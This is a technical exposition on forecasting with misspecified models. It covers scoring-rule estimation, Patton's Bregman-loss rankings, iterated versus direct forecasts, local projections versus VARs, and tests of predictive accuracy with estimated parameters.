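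Fitting by the score used for evaluation also gains less when the forecast is more flexible. Martin and colleagues took a weighted average of three simple normal models and chose the parameters and weights by each score. When the errors were skewed, which none of the three models could reproduce, the tail-score fits generally did best on their own measures. The log-score fit was best on all six measures when the errors were normal or $t$-distributed.

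There were also gains for daily S&P 500 returns from March 2006 to May 2020. For a GARCH(1,1) model with normal errors, fitting by the loss for the 5% quantile reduced that loss from 0.156 to 0.129. But fitting the same model by the 10% quantile loss produced a better log score than fitting it by the log score itself. The period included two market crashes, so the parameter that was best for past returns need not be best for later ones.

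### The efficiency of the likelihood

Maximum likelihood can be the better method even when the forecaster cares about a different loss. Hansen and Dumitrescu (2020), in *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?*, illustrate this with the LinEx loss,

$$L_c(u)=\frac{e^{cu}-cu-1}{c^2},$$

where $u$ is the outcome minus the forecast. If $c$ is positive, a forecast that is too low costs more than one that is too high by the same amount. The best constant forecast is $\frac1c\log E[e^{cY}]$.

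A forecaster can estimate this by replacing the expectation with a sample average, which is the same as minimising the loss on past data. Alternatively, the forecaster can assume that the data are normal. The best forecast is then $\mu+c\sigma^2/2$, and the sample mean and variance supply the two parameters. If the data really are normal with variance one, the ratio of the second method's estimation loss to the first's is, in large samples,

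$$\frac{c^2+c^4/2}{e^{c^2}-1}.$$

This ratio is 0.99 at $c=0.5$, 0.87 at $c=1$ and 0.22 at $c=2$. With 100 observations, the ratio at $c=2$ is 0.56, so the advantage is smaller but still substantial. Minimising the target loss is imprecise because a few of the largest observations dominate the average of $e^{cY}$. Hansen and Dumitrescu prove more generally that, under a correct likelihood, converting the maximum likelihood estimates into the best forecast is asymptotically at least as efficient as any other method in a broad class.

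They give two reasons why this advantage is easily lost. A misspecified likelihood no longer guarantees efficient estimates. More importantly, the formula that converts the likelihood's parameters into a forecast depends on the assumed distribution, so the forecast converges to the wrong value if that distribution is wrong.

For the repair times with $c=0.25$, the best forecast is 1.151 hours, but the normal formula converges to 1.125. In large samples, estimation adds about $1/n$ to the expected loss of the first method and $0.81/n$ to that of the normal formula, which also has an extra loss of 0.00033 at every sample size because the formula is wrong. The normal formula is therefore better up to about 570 observations and worse after that, even though the data are far from normal. With $c=0.5$, $e^{cY}$ has infinite variance, and the usual normal limit no longer holds for the first method.

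Hansen and Dumitrescu study this trade-off under local misspecification. At $c=1$, the two methods did equally well at a degree of non-normality that a 5% Jarque–Bera test detected in only 19% of samples. When the test detected the misspecification in 89% of samples, the likelihood-based method had twice the estimation loss of the other method. At $c=2$, the likelihood-based method still had half the other's loss when the detection rate was 19%. A forecaster therefore can't choose between the methods from a normality test alone, because which one is better also depends on the loss.

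### Two good losses, opposite rankings

Many losses have their lowest expected value at the true mean. They have the form

$$L(y,m)=\phi(y)-\phi(m)-\phi'(m)(y-m),$$

where φ is a strictly convex function, and statisticians call them Bregman losses. Squared error is the case $\phi(y)=y^2$. The derivative with respect to the forecast $m$ is $-\phi''(m)(y-m)$, so $\phi''$ has the same role as the weight $\nu$ for binary events.

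Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, uses a family of Bregman losses with $\phi(y)=2e^{ay}/a^2$. The loss approaches squared error as $a$ goes to zero, and a positive $a$ gives more weight to errors at high forecasts. In one of his examples, $y$ equals $x^2$ plus noise, $x$ is normal with mean and variance 1, and the forecaster fits a straight line.

| $a$ | Intercept | Slope | Forecast at $x=0$ (true mean 0) | Forecast at $x=3$ (true mean 9) |
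|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.25 | −3 | 4 | −3 | 9 |

The weights have the same effect as changing the predictor's distribution. The line for $a=0.25$ is the one that minimizing squared error would give if $x$ had mean 2 instead of 1.

The choice of loss can also reverse the ranking of finished forecasts. Patton shows that it cannot if one forecaster has all the information the other has, both use correct models, and neither has estimation error. Each forecast $m$ is then the true mean given the forecaster's information, and its expected loss simplifies to $E[\phi(Y)]-E[\phi(m)]$. The less informed forecast is an average of the better informed one, so by Jensen's inequality its $E[\phi(m)]$ is lower and its expected loss is higher for any convex $\phi$.

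If any of the conditions fails, the ranking can depend on φ. Suppose the outcome is the sum of three independent parts: a regular signal that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, a crisis term that is −5 with probability 0.05 and otherwise zero, and standard normal noise. One forecaster observes only the regular signal and predicts 0.75 when it is +1 and −1.25 when it is −1. The other observes only the crisis term and predicts its value, −5 or 0. Each forecast is the mean of the outcome given what the forecaster observes. Their expected losses are as follows.

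| $a$ | Regular-signal forecaster | Crisis forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5.72 | 3.46 |
| 0 (squared error) | 2.19 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.79 | 2.12 |

The order switches at $a\approx0.12$. A forecaster who fails to predict a crisis makes a forecast that is far too high. When $a$ is positive, the loss from such an error grows only linearly with its size, while the loss from a forecast that is too low grows exponentially.

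Estimation error and misspecification can also make the ranking of forecasts depend on the loss. In one of Patton's simulations, the data follow a persistent autoregression with five lags. A random walk forecast, which repeats the last value, is slightly misspecified but needs no estimation. Under squared error it beats the correct model with coefficients estimated from 100 observations, but the correct model does better under losses with $a$ greater than about 0.5.

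The ranking of real forecasts also depends on the loss. Patton finds that, under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff forecast US inflation better than the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which in turn did better than the Michigan survey of consumers. Losses that penalise errors in one direction more heavily change these rankings.

The choice of loss matters less in some cases. If the outcome and both forecasts are normal, and each forecast is the true mean given its own value, every loss in Patton's exponential family gives the same ranking. These conditions hold for forecasts in the running example that use different past values optimally. Sometimes one forecast also does better under all the losses considered, and Patton points to a method by Ehm and colleagues for checking all the relevant losses at once.

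Patton concludes that asking for "the mean" is not enough, and that whoever commissions a forecast should announce the exact loss in advance. This advice is sound when one user has one known loss, but a public weather service has many users with different cutoffs, and any single score favours some of them over others. All these rankings are by expected loss. With a limited record, chance can also change the order, which is the subject of "Testing the accuracy of forecasts with estimated parameters".

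### Bayesian updating by a predictive score

A Bayesian can also aim at a chosen score. The likelihood is the exponential of the total log score, and Loaiza-Maya, Martin and Frazier (2021), in *Focused Bayesian Prediction*, replace the log score with the measure of accuracy that matters to the user:

$$\pi(\theta\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\,\exp\Big\{w\sum_t S(P_\theta,y_t)\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior and $w$ is a positive constant. As the sample grows, the posterior concentrates on the pseudo-true parameter for the chosen score. The forecasts then approach those of a model fitted by the same score, so the gains again depend on how compatible the model is with the process.

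In large samples, the constant $w$ affects only the spread of the posterior. With one parameter, the posterior has the same variance as the estimator if $w=H/J$, where $H$ and $J$ come from the sandwich covariance for the chosen score. For the Poisson model of emergency calls and the log score, this gives $w=0.5$. With several parameters, a single constant generally can't correct the whole covariance matrix.

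Even with the right width, such a posterior eventually concentrates on one member of a wrong family. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, instead judge a distribution over parameters by the forecast obtained by averaging over it. If the model is misspecified, the best distribution by this criterion need not shrink to a point. For the emergency calls, it is a gamma distribution for the Poisson mean, because averaging over it reproduces the true distribution of calls exactly.

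## Forecasting several steps ahead

An iterated forecast applies a fitted one-step model repeatedly, which for an AR(1) gives $\hat\varphi^h y_n$ at $h$ steps. A direct forecast instead uses a regression of $y_{t+h}$ on $y_t$. The two coefficients converge to the same value if the model is correct, but generally to different values if it is misspecified, because the iterated coefficient comes from the parameters that are best for one-step forecasts, while the direct coefficient minimises the squared error at $h$ steps.

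### Bias and variance in the running example

In the running example, an AR(1) fitted to a moving average, the one-step coefficient converges to 0.4 and the iterated two-step coefficient to 0.16. The direct two-step coefficient converges to the correct value, the second autocorrelation, which is zero. In large samples, the mean squared error is therefore 1.25 for the direct forecast and $1.25+0.16^2\times1.25=1.282$ for the iterated forecast.

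The iterated forecast has less estimation error. The direct coefficient has a large-sample variance of $1.32/n$, so estimating it adds $1.32\times1.25/n=1.65/n$ to the expected squared error of the direct forecast. Estimating $\varphi$ adds only about $0.79/n$ for the iterated forecast. The table gives the approximate total loss relative to the best forecast.

| Observations | Iterated | Direct |
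|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.017 |
| 1,000 | 0.033 | 0.002 |

The direct forecast becomes the better one at about 27 observations, although large-sample formulas are rough at that size.

If the data follow an AR(1), the iterated forecast has no bias and keeps its lower variance. With $\varphi=0.4$ and a shock variance of one, estimation adds $0.64/n$ to the iterated two-step loss and $1.48/n$ to the direct one. The difference can be much larger at long horizons. With $\varphi=0.8$, the direct twelve-step coefficient has more than eleven times the variance of the iterated one. The errors in the direct regression overlap in time and are therefore correlated, and least squares does not account for this correlation.

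The choice therefore trades bias against variance. In the usual large-sample theory, the data-generating process is fixed, so the variance shrinks like $1/n$ while the bias stays, and the direct forecast eventually becomes more accurate however small the misspecification is. This can take a very large sample. If the moving-average coefficient is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the direct two-step forecast becomes better only after about 10,000 observations, so the large-sample result is of little use to a forecaster with 100.

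### Letting the model's error shrink

Frank Schorfheide proposed a different approximation in 2005, based on the local misspecification that Müller and Stock also use for prediction intervals. González-Casasús and Schorfheide (2026), in *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs*, restate and extend it. The data follow

$$y_t=Fy_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt n}\,z_t,\qquad z_t=\sum_{j\ge1}A_j\varepsilon_{t-j},$$

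where $z_t$ is the part that an AR(1) misses and α sets its size. The squared bias, $\alpha^2/n$ times a constant, then stays in proportion to the variance, so the limit still resembles the choice in a real sample.

For one variable, let $c_k$ be the covariance between $z_t$ and $y_{t-k}$. Both estimators of the $h$-step coefficient then satisfy

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat\psi-F^h)\to N(\alpha\mu,\,V),$$

with the same $F^h$ but different values of μ and $V$:

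$$\mu_{\text{iterated}}=hF^{h-1}\frac{c_1}{\operatorname{Var}(y)},\qquad \mu_{\text{direct}}=\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}F^j\,\frac{c_{h-j}}{\operatorname{Var}(y)} .$$

The best $h$-step coefficient is $F^h+\alpha\mu_{\text{direct}}/\sqrt n$ to this order, so the direct estimator is centred correctly for forecasting. The loss relative to the best forecast, multiplied by $n$, approaches

$$\operatorname{Var}(y)\,\big[\alpha^2(\mu-\mu_{\text{direct}})^2+V\big]+C,$$

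where $C$ is the same for both.

A single missing moving-average term shows how this works. Let $A_1=1$, let the other $A_j$ be zero and let the shocks have variance one. Two steps ahead, apart from $C$, the iterated forecast has a scaled loss of $4F^2+\alpha^2F^2(1-F^2)$ and the direct forecast has $1+3F^2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{direct}-\text{iterated}=(1-F^2)(1-\alpha^2F^2),$$

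so the direct forecast is better when $|\alpha F|>1$. With $F=0.8$ and 100 observations, this means a moving-average coefficient above 0.125. At the break-even point, a 5% test for the missing term would detect it in only 17% of samples. A forecaster who iterates unless such a test rejects the model will therefore iterate too often when the misspecification is moderate.

### A criterion for the choice

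Comparing the two methods by their errors on the estimation data won't do, because the direct regression minimises exactly those errors. Schorfheide's prediction criterion adds a penalty:

$$PC=n\times\text{in-sample mean squared error}+2\hat K .$$

The term $\hat K$ estimates the covariance between the candidate's coefficients and those of the direct regression with the largest number of lags considered, weighted by the variance of the predictors. It is larger for a candidate that fits more of the sampling noise.

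If at most one lag is allowed, the criterion selects the direct forecast when the two estimated coefficients differ by more than $\sqrt2$ standard errors. For two steps, that standard error is $(1-\hat\varphi^2)/\sqrt n$. Suppose 100 observations from the running example give estimates equal to the large-sample values, 0.16 and 0. The difference is 1.9 standard errors, so the criterion selects the direct forecast, although a 5% test would not reject equality. Under a correct model, the criterion would select the direct forecast in about 16% of samples.

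The criterion estimates the forecast loss without bias in large samples, apart from a constant that does not affect rankings, but it remains noisy however large the sample is.

González-Casasús and Schorfheide extend the criterion to vector autoregressions (VARs) and use it to choose the iterated or direct method, the number of lags, and the amount of shrinkage together. Shrinkage pulls the estimated coefficients towards preset values, here those of a separate random walk for each series. It adds bias but lowers variance, so it can change how the methods and lag lengths rank. For example, a direct forecast with two lags can be worse than one with a single lag before shrinkage and better after it.

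They tested the method on 5,000 simulated samples per design, calibrated to US quarterly data from 1962 to 2019. The next table shows results for six-step forecasts with seven variables and 250 observations. Each number is the reduction in scaled forecast loss relative to a direct forecast with six lags and no shrinkage, so higher is better. The last column shows a standard Bayesian method, which picks one VAR by its marginal likelihood (the probability of the data averaged over the prior) and iterates it to every horizon.

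| Misspecification | Direct | Iterated | Chosen by PC | Share direct | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 249 | 255 | 251 | 13% | 274 |
| Mild | 166 | 160 | 160 | 59% | 135 |
| Stronger at lags 4 and 8 | 171 | 148 | 162 | 78% | 152 |

The criterion adapts in the right direction, but across all the misspecified designs this approach has a lower loss than the Bayesian one in just 13 of 24 cases. With twenty variables and a horizon of two steps, the Bayesian method has the lower loss in all six cases, sometimes by a wide margin. González-Casasús and Schorfheide's conclusion that their approach works much better under misspecification is therefore too strong. Without misspecification, the Bayesian method has the lower loss in all 12 cases.

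Iteration has also done well on real data. Massimiliano Marcellino, James Stock and Mark Watson compared the two methods in 2006 on more than 150 monthly macroeconomic series. According to González-Casasús and Schorfheide, iterated forecasts had smaller errors in many settings but not all. Economic series are surely not exact autoregressions, so iteration probably did better because its bias was often smaller than the extra variance of the direct regressions.

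### Choosing among a fixed set of wrong models

Hsu, Ing and Tong (2019), in *On Model Selection from a Finite Family of Possibly Misspecified Time Series Models*, return to misspecification that does not shrink. They consider a forecaster with a fixed list of direct regressions, all of them possibly wrong. Let $x_t$ be the predictors, $R$ the expectation of $x_tx_t^\top$, and $\varepsilon_{t,h}$ the error of the best linear $h$-step forecast from $x_t$. The expected squared error of the estimated forecast is then

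$$E[\varepsilon_{n,h}^2]+\frac{L_h}{n}$$

plus smaller terms, where

$$L_h=\operatorname{tr}(R^{-1}C_{h,0})+2\sum_{s=1}^{h-1}\operatorname{tr}(R^{-1}C_{h,s}),\qquad C_{h,s}=E[x_tx_{t+s}^\top\,\varepsilon_{t,h}\,\varepsilon_{t+s,h}].$$

They call the first part the misspecification index and $L_h$ the variability index. It is surprising that the sum stops at $s=h-1$, because the errors of a misspecified model can be correlated with the predictors at much longer lags. Those longer correlations affect the variance of the estimate, but they also produce a cross term between estimation and misspecification, and the two effects cancel, as they do for the one-step forecast in the running example, where $L_1=1.05$. For the direct two-step forecast,

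$$L_2=\frac{1.5625+2(0.25)}{1.25}=1.65 .$$

Adding $y_{n-1}$ as a second predictor leaves the misspecification index at 1.25 but raises $L_2$ to 2.98, so the smaller regression is better.

Hsu and colleagues' criterion estimates both indices. In large samples it picks a model with the smallest misspecification index and, among ties, the one with the smallest variability index. They report that neither AIC nor BIC, the two most common criteria, guarantees this choice when all the models on such a fixed list are wrong. Once the sample is large enough, an arbitrarily small advantage in the misspecification index outweighs any disadvantage in the variability index, a weakness shared by all theory that holds misspecification fixed as the sample grows.

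### From forecasts to impulse responses

Macroeconomists use the same two methods to estimate impulse responses, the effects of a shock on later values of a series. They call the direct version a local projection and usually obtain the iterated version from a VAR. A forecast weights observed values, whereas an impulse response isolates one shock from everything that happened before it. In the running example, a shock's effect on the next value is 0.5, but the best AR(1) weight on $y_n$ is 0.4, because $y_n$ also contains half of the previous shock.

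A local projection includes lagged values as controls to remove the influence of earlier shocks. The researcher reports only the coefficient on the current value.

| Steps after the shock | True effect | AR(1), iterated | Direct, no control | Local projection, one lagged control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.476 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.064 | 0 | 0 |

Local projections and VARs estimate the same impulse responses when lags are unrestricted, as Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2021) proved in *Local Projections and VARs Estimate the Same Impulse Responses*. With the few lags that researchers often use, the two methods' estimates can differ substantially.

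Extra lags also add less sampling error to an impulse response estimate than to a forecast. A forecast uses all the estimated coefficients, so each added lag contributes error. In the theory of González-Casasús and Schorfheide, a local projection without shrinkage has the same large-sample variance for any number of lags above the minimum needed for correct centring. They therefore advise against choosing an impulse response estimator by its forecasting performance, and propose a separate criterion for its mean squared error. They applied both criteria to 1,000 randomly drawn sets of seven quarterly US series from 1984 to 2019. At most horizons, when lag length and shrinkage were also chosen from the data, the impulse response criterion selected the local projection in fewer than half of the sets. The forecast criterion generally selected more shrinkage. The true responses are unobserved,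 so these results do not show how accurate the selected estimates are.

### Why local projections tolerate misspecification

José Luis Montiel Olea, Mikkel Plagborg-Møller, Eric Qian and Christian Wolf study confidence intervals for impulse responses in *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* (2026). They allow the model's error to shrink like $n^{-\zeta}$, so it can be much larger than Schorfheide's $n^{-1/2}$.

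The argument adapts the formula for omitted-variable bias, in which the bias in a regression coefficient is the omitted variable's effect on the outcome multiplied by its association with the regressor. In a local projection, the omitted variables are the older shocks that the lagged controls fail to capture. Their remaining effect on the outcome is of order $n^{-\zeta}$. After the controls remove the predictable part of the current value, the remainder is almost entirely the new shock, and the remainder's association with the older shocks is also of order $n^{-\zeta}$. The bias is therefore of order $n^{-2\zeta}$, and it would vanish if either factor were zero, which is the double robustness that the title refers to.

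The VAR estimate has a bias of order $n^{-\zeta}$, without the second small factor that shrinks the local projection bias. With 10,000 observations and $\zeta=0.3$, and ignoring constants, sampling noise is 0.01, the VAR bias is 0.063 and the local projection bias is 0.004. For any $\zeta$ above one quarter, in large samples, the local projection bias is negligible relative to sampling noise and the usual local projection interval has the right coverage. This range of $\zeta$ includes misspecification that a test would detect with probability approaching one.

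### A bound on the bias

To see how wrong the VAR interval can be when the misspecification is too small to detect reliably, we return to the one-variable process with an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, set $\alpha=1$, and measure the size of the misspecification by $M=\sqrt{\sum A_j^2}$. The variance of the missing part is then $M^2/n$ times the variance of the shocks, which is 1% of the shock variance when $M=1$ and $n=100$.

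The true response after $h$ steps is $F^h+n^{-1/2}\sum_{j=1}^hF^{h-j}A_j$. The iterated estimate is centred at $F^h+n^{-1/2}\,hF^{h-1}(1-F^2)\sum_{j\ge1}F^{j-1}A_j$. Its bias, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, is therefore a weighted sum $\sum_jw_jA_j$, with

$$w_j=hF^{h-1}(1-F^2)F^{j-1}-F^{h-j}\,\mathbf 1\{j\le h\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1\{j\le h\}$ is one up to lag $h$ and zero afterwards. Squaring and adding the weights gives

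$$\sum_jw_j^2=\underbrace{\frac{1-F^{2h}}{1-F^2}}_{V_{LP}}-\underbrace{h^2F^{2h-2}(1-F^2)}_{V_{AR}} .$$

These two terms are the large-sample variances, multiplied by $n$, of the local projection with one lagged control and of the iterated estimate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{\text{standard deviation}}\le M\sqrt{\frac{V_{LP}}{V_{AR}}-1},$$

and some pattern of $A_j$ attains the bound. Montiel Olea and colleagues establish the same bound for VARs. With $F=0.8$ and $M=1$ it has the following consequences for a nominal 95% interval from the AR(1).

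| Steps after the shock | Standard deviation × √n, AR(1) | Standard deviation × √n, local projection | Largest bias, in AR(1) standard deviations | Lowest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 73% |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.52 | 0.73 | 89% |
| 8 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 1.29 | 75% |
| 12 | 0.62 | 1.66 | 2.50 | 30% |

The AR(1) interval is most misleading at the horizons where it looks most precise. After twelve steps it is just over a third as long as the local projection interval, because iteration forces the estimated response towards zero whether or not the true response does the same.

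The 2024 version of *Double Robustness of Local Projections and Some Unpleasant VARithmetic* calls this a "no free lunch" result. The worst-case bias and loss of coverage are small if and only if the VAR estimate has nearly the same variance as the local projection. In general, the conventional VAR interval is reliable only if the VAR includes so many lags that its estimate is no more precise than the local projection.

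Testing the model first offers little protection against bias. A Hausman test compares the two estimates and rejects the VAR if they differ by more than sampling error explains. The difference between the estimates has variance $(V_{LP}-V_{AR})/n$, and the largest bias is $M$ times the standard deviation of that difference. When $M=1$ and the bias is at its largest, a 5% test rejects in 17% of samples.

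A wider VAR interval can restore coverage, but the researcher must assume a limit on $M$. If the VAR standard error is half that of the local projection and $M$ is at most one, the interval needs a half-width of 3.38 VAR standard errors, which is still less than the local projection's 3.92. If $M$ can be as large as two, the required half-width is 5.11.

These are worst cases, and many patterns of misspecification do less harm. With $F=0.8$ and a horizon of four, putting all the misspecification on the first lag leaves coverage at almost 95%, and putting it all on the fourth lag reduces it to 92%. Montiel Olea and colleagues reply that economic theory can't rule out the harmful patterns in advance. This is persuasive for someone who must defend an interval without knowing the pattern, but we can't tell from the bound how often published VAR intervals miss.

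Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in their primer, *Local Projections or VARs?*, using four well-known applications on monetary policy, taxes, government purchases and technology. Beyond a horizon of one year, the VAR standard errors were often much smaller than the local projection ones, and the point estimates often differed by far more than one VAR standard error. This is the situation in which the bound allows serious undercoverage.

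The primer nevertheless finds that VARs with few lags usually have the lower mean squared error, and it recommends local projections or VARs with many lags because of their intervals. Someone who needs only a point estimate may reasonably prefer a VAR with few lags. At $M=1$ the two methods have the same worst-case mean squared error, since the VAR's squared bias exactly offsets its lower variance. Averaging them can then give a lower worst-case error than either. After twelve steps in the example, each has a worst-case mean squared error of $2.76/n$, and their simple average has $1.57/n$. *Targeted Local Projections* (Nemtyrev and Boldea, 2026) proposes such an average with weights estimated separately for each horizon. It has a lower variance than the local projection but keeps part of the VAR's bias, so its intervals can still cover too rarely.

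### Are equal lag lengths a fair comparison?

Julian Ludwig argued in 2026 that giving the two methods the same number of lags, as comparisons usually do, does not make them equally complex. He showed that a local projection with $p$ lags at horizon $h$ is an exact combination of VARs with up to $p+h-1$ lags. At a long horizon, a local projection therefore uses more of the data's autocorrelations than a VAR with the same number of lags.

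The running example shows this with two steps and one lag. The best AR(2) has coefficients 0.476 and −0.190, and the best AR(1) has 0.4. A forecaster who goes from $y_n$ to $y_{n+1}$ with the AR(1), and then to $y_{n+2}$ with the AR(2), gives $y_n$ a total weight of

$$0.476\times0.4-0.190=0,$$

which is the direct coefficient. So the direct regression on one value corresponds to a combination of models with one and two lags. The advantage of the direct forecast over the iterated AR(1) comes partly from this extra flexibility, and a longer autoregression gains much of it too.

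| Lags in the iterated model | Two-step loss from misspecification |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032 |
| 2 | 0.0086 |
| 3 | 0.0022 |

Ludwig's objection weakens any claim that direct methods are better simply because they are direct. It is consistent with the "no free lunch" result, which already implies that a VAR with enough lags is as robust as a local projection and no more precise. A forecaster should let the number of lags differ between the methods, as González-Casasús and Schorfheide do when they choose the method and the lag length together.

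## Testing the accuracy of forecasts with estimated parameters

One forecast can have a lower average loss than another over a limited record by chance. Forecasters use tests of predictive accuracy to judge whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. Estimated parameters complicate these tests because they add a second source of sampling error. Researchers also disagree about whether to compare the models at their pseudo-true parameters or the forecasts actually made, which include estimation error.

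### The Diebold–Mariano test

In an out-of-sample experiment, the forecaster reserves the first $R$ observations for estimation and then makes $P$ forecasts, each from data available at the time. Under the fixed scheme, the forecaster estimates the parameters once, from the first $R$ observations. Under the other two schemes, the forecaster re-estimates them before each forecast, using the latest $R$ observations in the rolling scheme and all observations so far in the recursive scheme.

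Let $d_t$ be the loss of one forecast minus the loss of the other in period $t$, and $\bar d$ its average. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the following statistic in 1995:

$$DM=\sqrt P\,\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the long-run variance of $d_t$. If the differences are stationary, with short dependence and finite variance, the statistic is approximately standard normal when the expected difference is zero. The forecaster rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

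In the running example of an AR(1) fitted to a moving average, the best AR(1) has an expected squared error of 1.05, compared with 1.25 for a forecast of zero. The long-run variance of the difference in squared errors is 0.946, so the average difference over 100 forecasts has a standard error of 0.097. The expected improvement of 0.20 is 2.06 standard errors, so the test would detect it in about 54% of samples.

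The normal approximation can be poor with few forecasts. *ForeComp* (2026) notes that the test's small-sample behaviour depends on the variance estimator and the approximation used for the critical values. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) allows for the randomness of $\hat\sigma^2$. If the variance estimate averages $m$ low-frequency components, the statistic follows a $t$ distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With $m=5$, the two-sided 5% critical value is 2.23. Neither normal nor $t$ critical values work if the loss differences have infinite variance. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) finds that a 5% test can then reject a true null hypothesis up to 70% of the time.

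### What estimation error adds

The Diebold–Mariano calculation takes the forecasts as given. If the hypothesis concerns the models at their pseudo-true parameters, the average loss difference also contains error from estimating those parameters. West (1996), in *Asymptotic Inference about Predictive Ability*, derived the resulting distribution. For one parameter θ,

$$\sqrt P\,\big(\bar d-E[d_t(\theta^*)]\big)\to N(0,\Omega),\qquad \Omega=S+2\lambda_1FC+\lambda_2F^2V.$$

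The terms are as follows.

- $S$ is the long-run variance of the loss difference at $\theta^*$, which is all that the Diebold–Mariano statistic allows for.
- $F$ is the derivative of the expected loss difference with respect to θ, at $\theta^*$.
- $V$ is the sandwich variance of $\sqrt n(\hat\theta-\theta^*)$.
- $C$ is the long-run covariance between the loss differences and the individual observations' contributions to the estimation error.
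- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ depend on the estimation scheme and on π, the limit of $P/R$.

With several parameters, these terms become vectors and matrices. The factors for the rolling and fixed schemes come from *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability* (West and McCracken, 1995).

| Scheme | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | Values at $\pi=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | $1-\frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi}$ | $2\big(1-\frac{\ln(1+\pi)}{\pi}\big)$ | 0.31 and 0.61 |
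| Rolling, $\pi\le1$ | $\pi/2$ | $\pi-\pi^2/3$ | 0.50 and 0.67 |
| Fixed | 0 | $\pi$ | 0 and 1 |

The logarithm arises because recursive estimates reuse each observation. An observation at time $s$ in the evaluation period enters the later estimates with weights $1/s$, $1/(s+1)$ and so on, which add up to about $\ln((R+P)/s)$. This sum averages $1-\ln(1+\pi)/\pi$ over the evaluation period, or $1-\ln2=0.31$ when the two parts of the sample are equally long.

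All the added terms contain $F$, so they vanish if $F=0$. This happens when the forecaster estimates both models by least squares and compares them by squared error. Each pseudo-true parameter then minimises its own model's expected squared error, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. A small estimation error therefore has no first-order effect on the expected loss, even if both models are misspecified. The ordinary Diebold–Mariano test is then valid in large samples, as long as $S$ is positive.

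This protection can disappear if the forecaster estimates with one loss function and evaluates with another. In the running example, we can use squared error to compare the iterated two-step forecast, $\varphi^2y_t$, with a forecast of zero. Since $\varphi^*=0.4$ is best for one step but not for two, $F=0.32$. The other terms are $S=0.206$, $V=0.622$ and $C=-0.251$. At $\pi=1$, the variance Ω is 0.195 under recursive estimation, 0.168 under rolling estimation and 0.269 under fixed estimation. Under the fixed scheme, a 5% test that uses $S$ alone will reject the true loss difference in about 9% of samples. If an AR(1) had generated the data, $F$ would be zero here too.

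Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, explain that the added terms can also cancel. Suppose a forecaster predicts independent observations by their past mean and tests whether the forecast errors average zero. Under the recursive scheme, the forecast errors are uncorrelated, so the usual variance is right in large samples. Under the fixed scheme, all $P$ errors contain the same error in the estimated mean, which multiplies the variance by $1+\pi$. At $\pi=1$, an uncorrected 5% test rejects in 17% of samples. In theory, estimation error is also negligible when the evaluation period is short relative to the estimation sample, but in West and McCracken's simulations a ratio of $P/R=0.25$ was not always small enough.

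### When one model contains the other

West's result requires Ω to be positive. This condition fails if one model is a special case of the other and the extra parameters have a pseudo-true value of zero. The two forecasts are then identical at the pseudo-true parameters, so their loss difference is zero in every period and has zero variance. A forecast of zero is the special case $\varphi=0$ of an AR(1), but this nesting causes no problem in the running example because $\varphi^*$ is 0.4.

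Clark and McCracken (2012), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, use a simpler example. The data are $y_{t+1}=\mu+u_{t+1}$, and the forecaster compares a forecast of zero with the sample mean. If $a_t$ is the error in the estimated mean, the difference in squared errors is

$$\mu^2+2\mu u_{t+1}+2u_{t+1}a_t-a_t^2 .$$

When $\mu=0$, only the last two terms remain, and their expectation is $-\sigma^2/t$ if the mean is estimated from $t$ observations. The larger model is therefore expected to forecast worse, even though the two models are equally accurate at their pseudo-true parameters. Normal critical values don't account for this negative expectation, so the test rejects too rarely.

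Clark and McCracken obtain separate critical values for such comparisons, by simulation or a bootstrap. One of their statistics is

$$\text{MSE-}F=P\times\frac{MSE_{\text{small}}-MSE_{\text{large}}}{MSE_{\text{large}}}.$$

Its limiting distribution is not normal, and earlier work expressed it through integrals of random paths. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, found a much simpler form. For recursive one-step forecasts with one extra parameter and errors of constant variance, the limit is

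$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{1+\pi}}\,(\chi^2_a-\chi^2_b)-\ln(1+\pi),$$

where the two chi-squared variables are independent and have one degree of freedom each. At $\pi=1$ the average is −0.69, and the larger model has the lower mean squared error in only 21% of samples. The 5% critical value is 1.56. With 100 forecasts, the test therefore rejects if the smaller model's mean squared error is more than 1.6% above the larger model's.

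Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed adding back the squared difference between the two forecasts, which is $a_t^2$ in the example with $\mu=0$. This leaves $2u_{t+1}a_t$, whose expectation is zero. Normal critical values then work reasonably well in many but not all cases.

### Testing the forecasting method

All these tests concern the pseudo-true parameters, which forecasters never have. Giacomini and White argue in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2003; final version published in 2006) that someone choosing a forecast should compare forecasting methods, which include the estimation procedure and the choice of data as well as the model.

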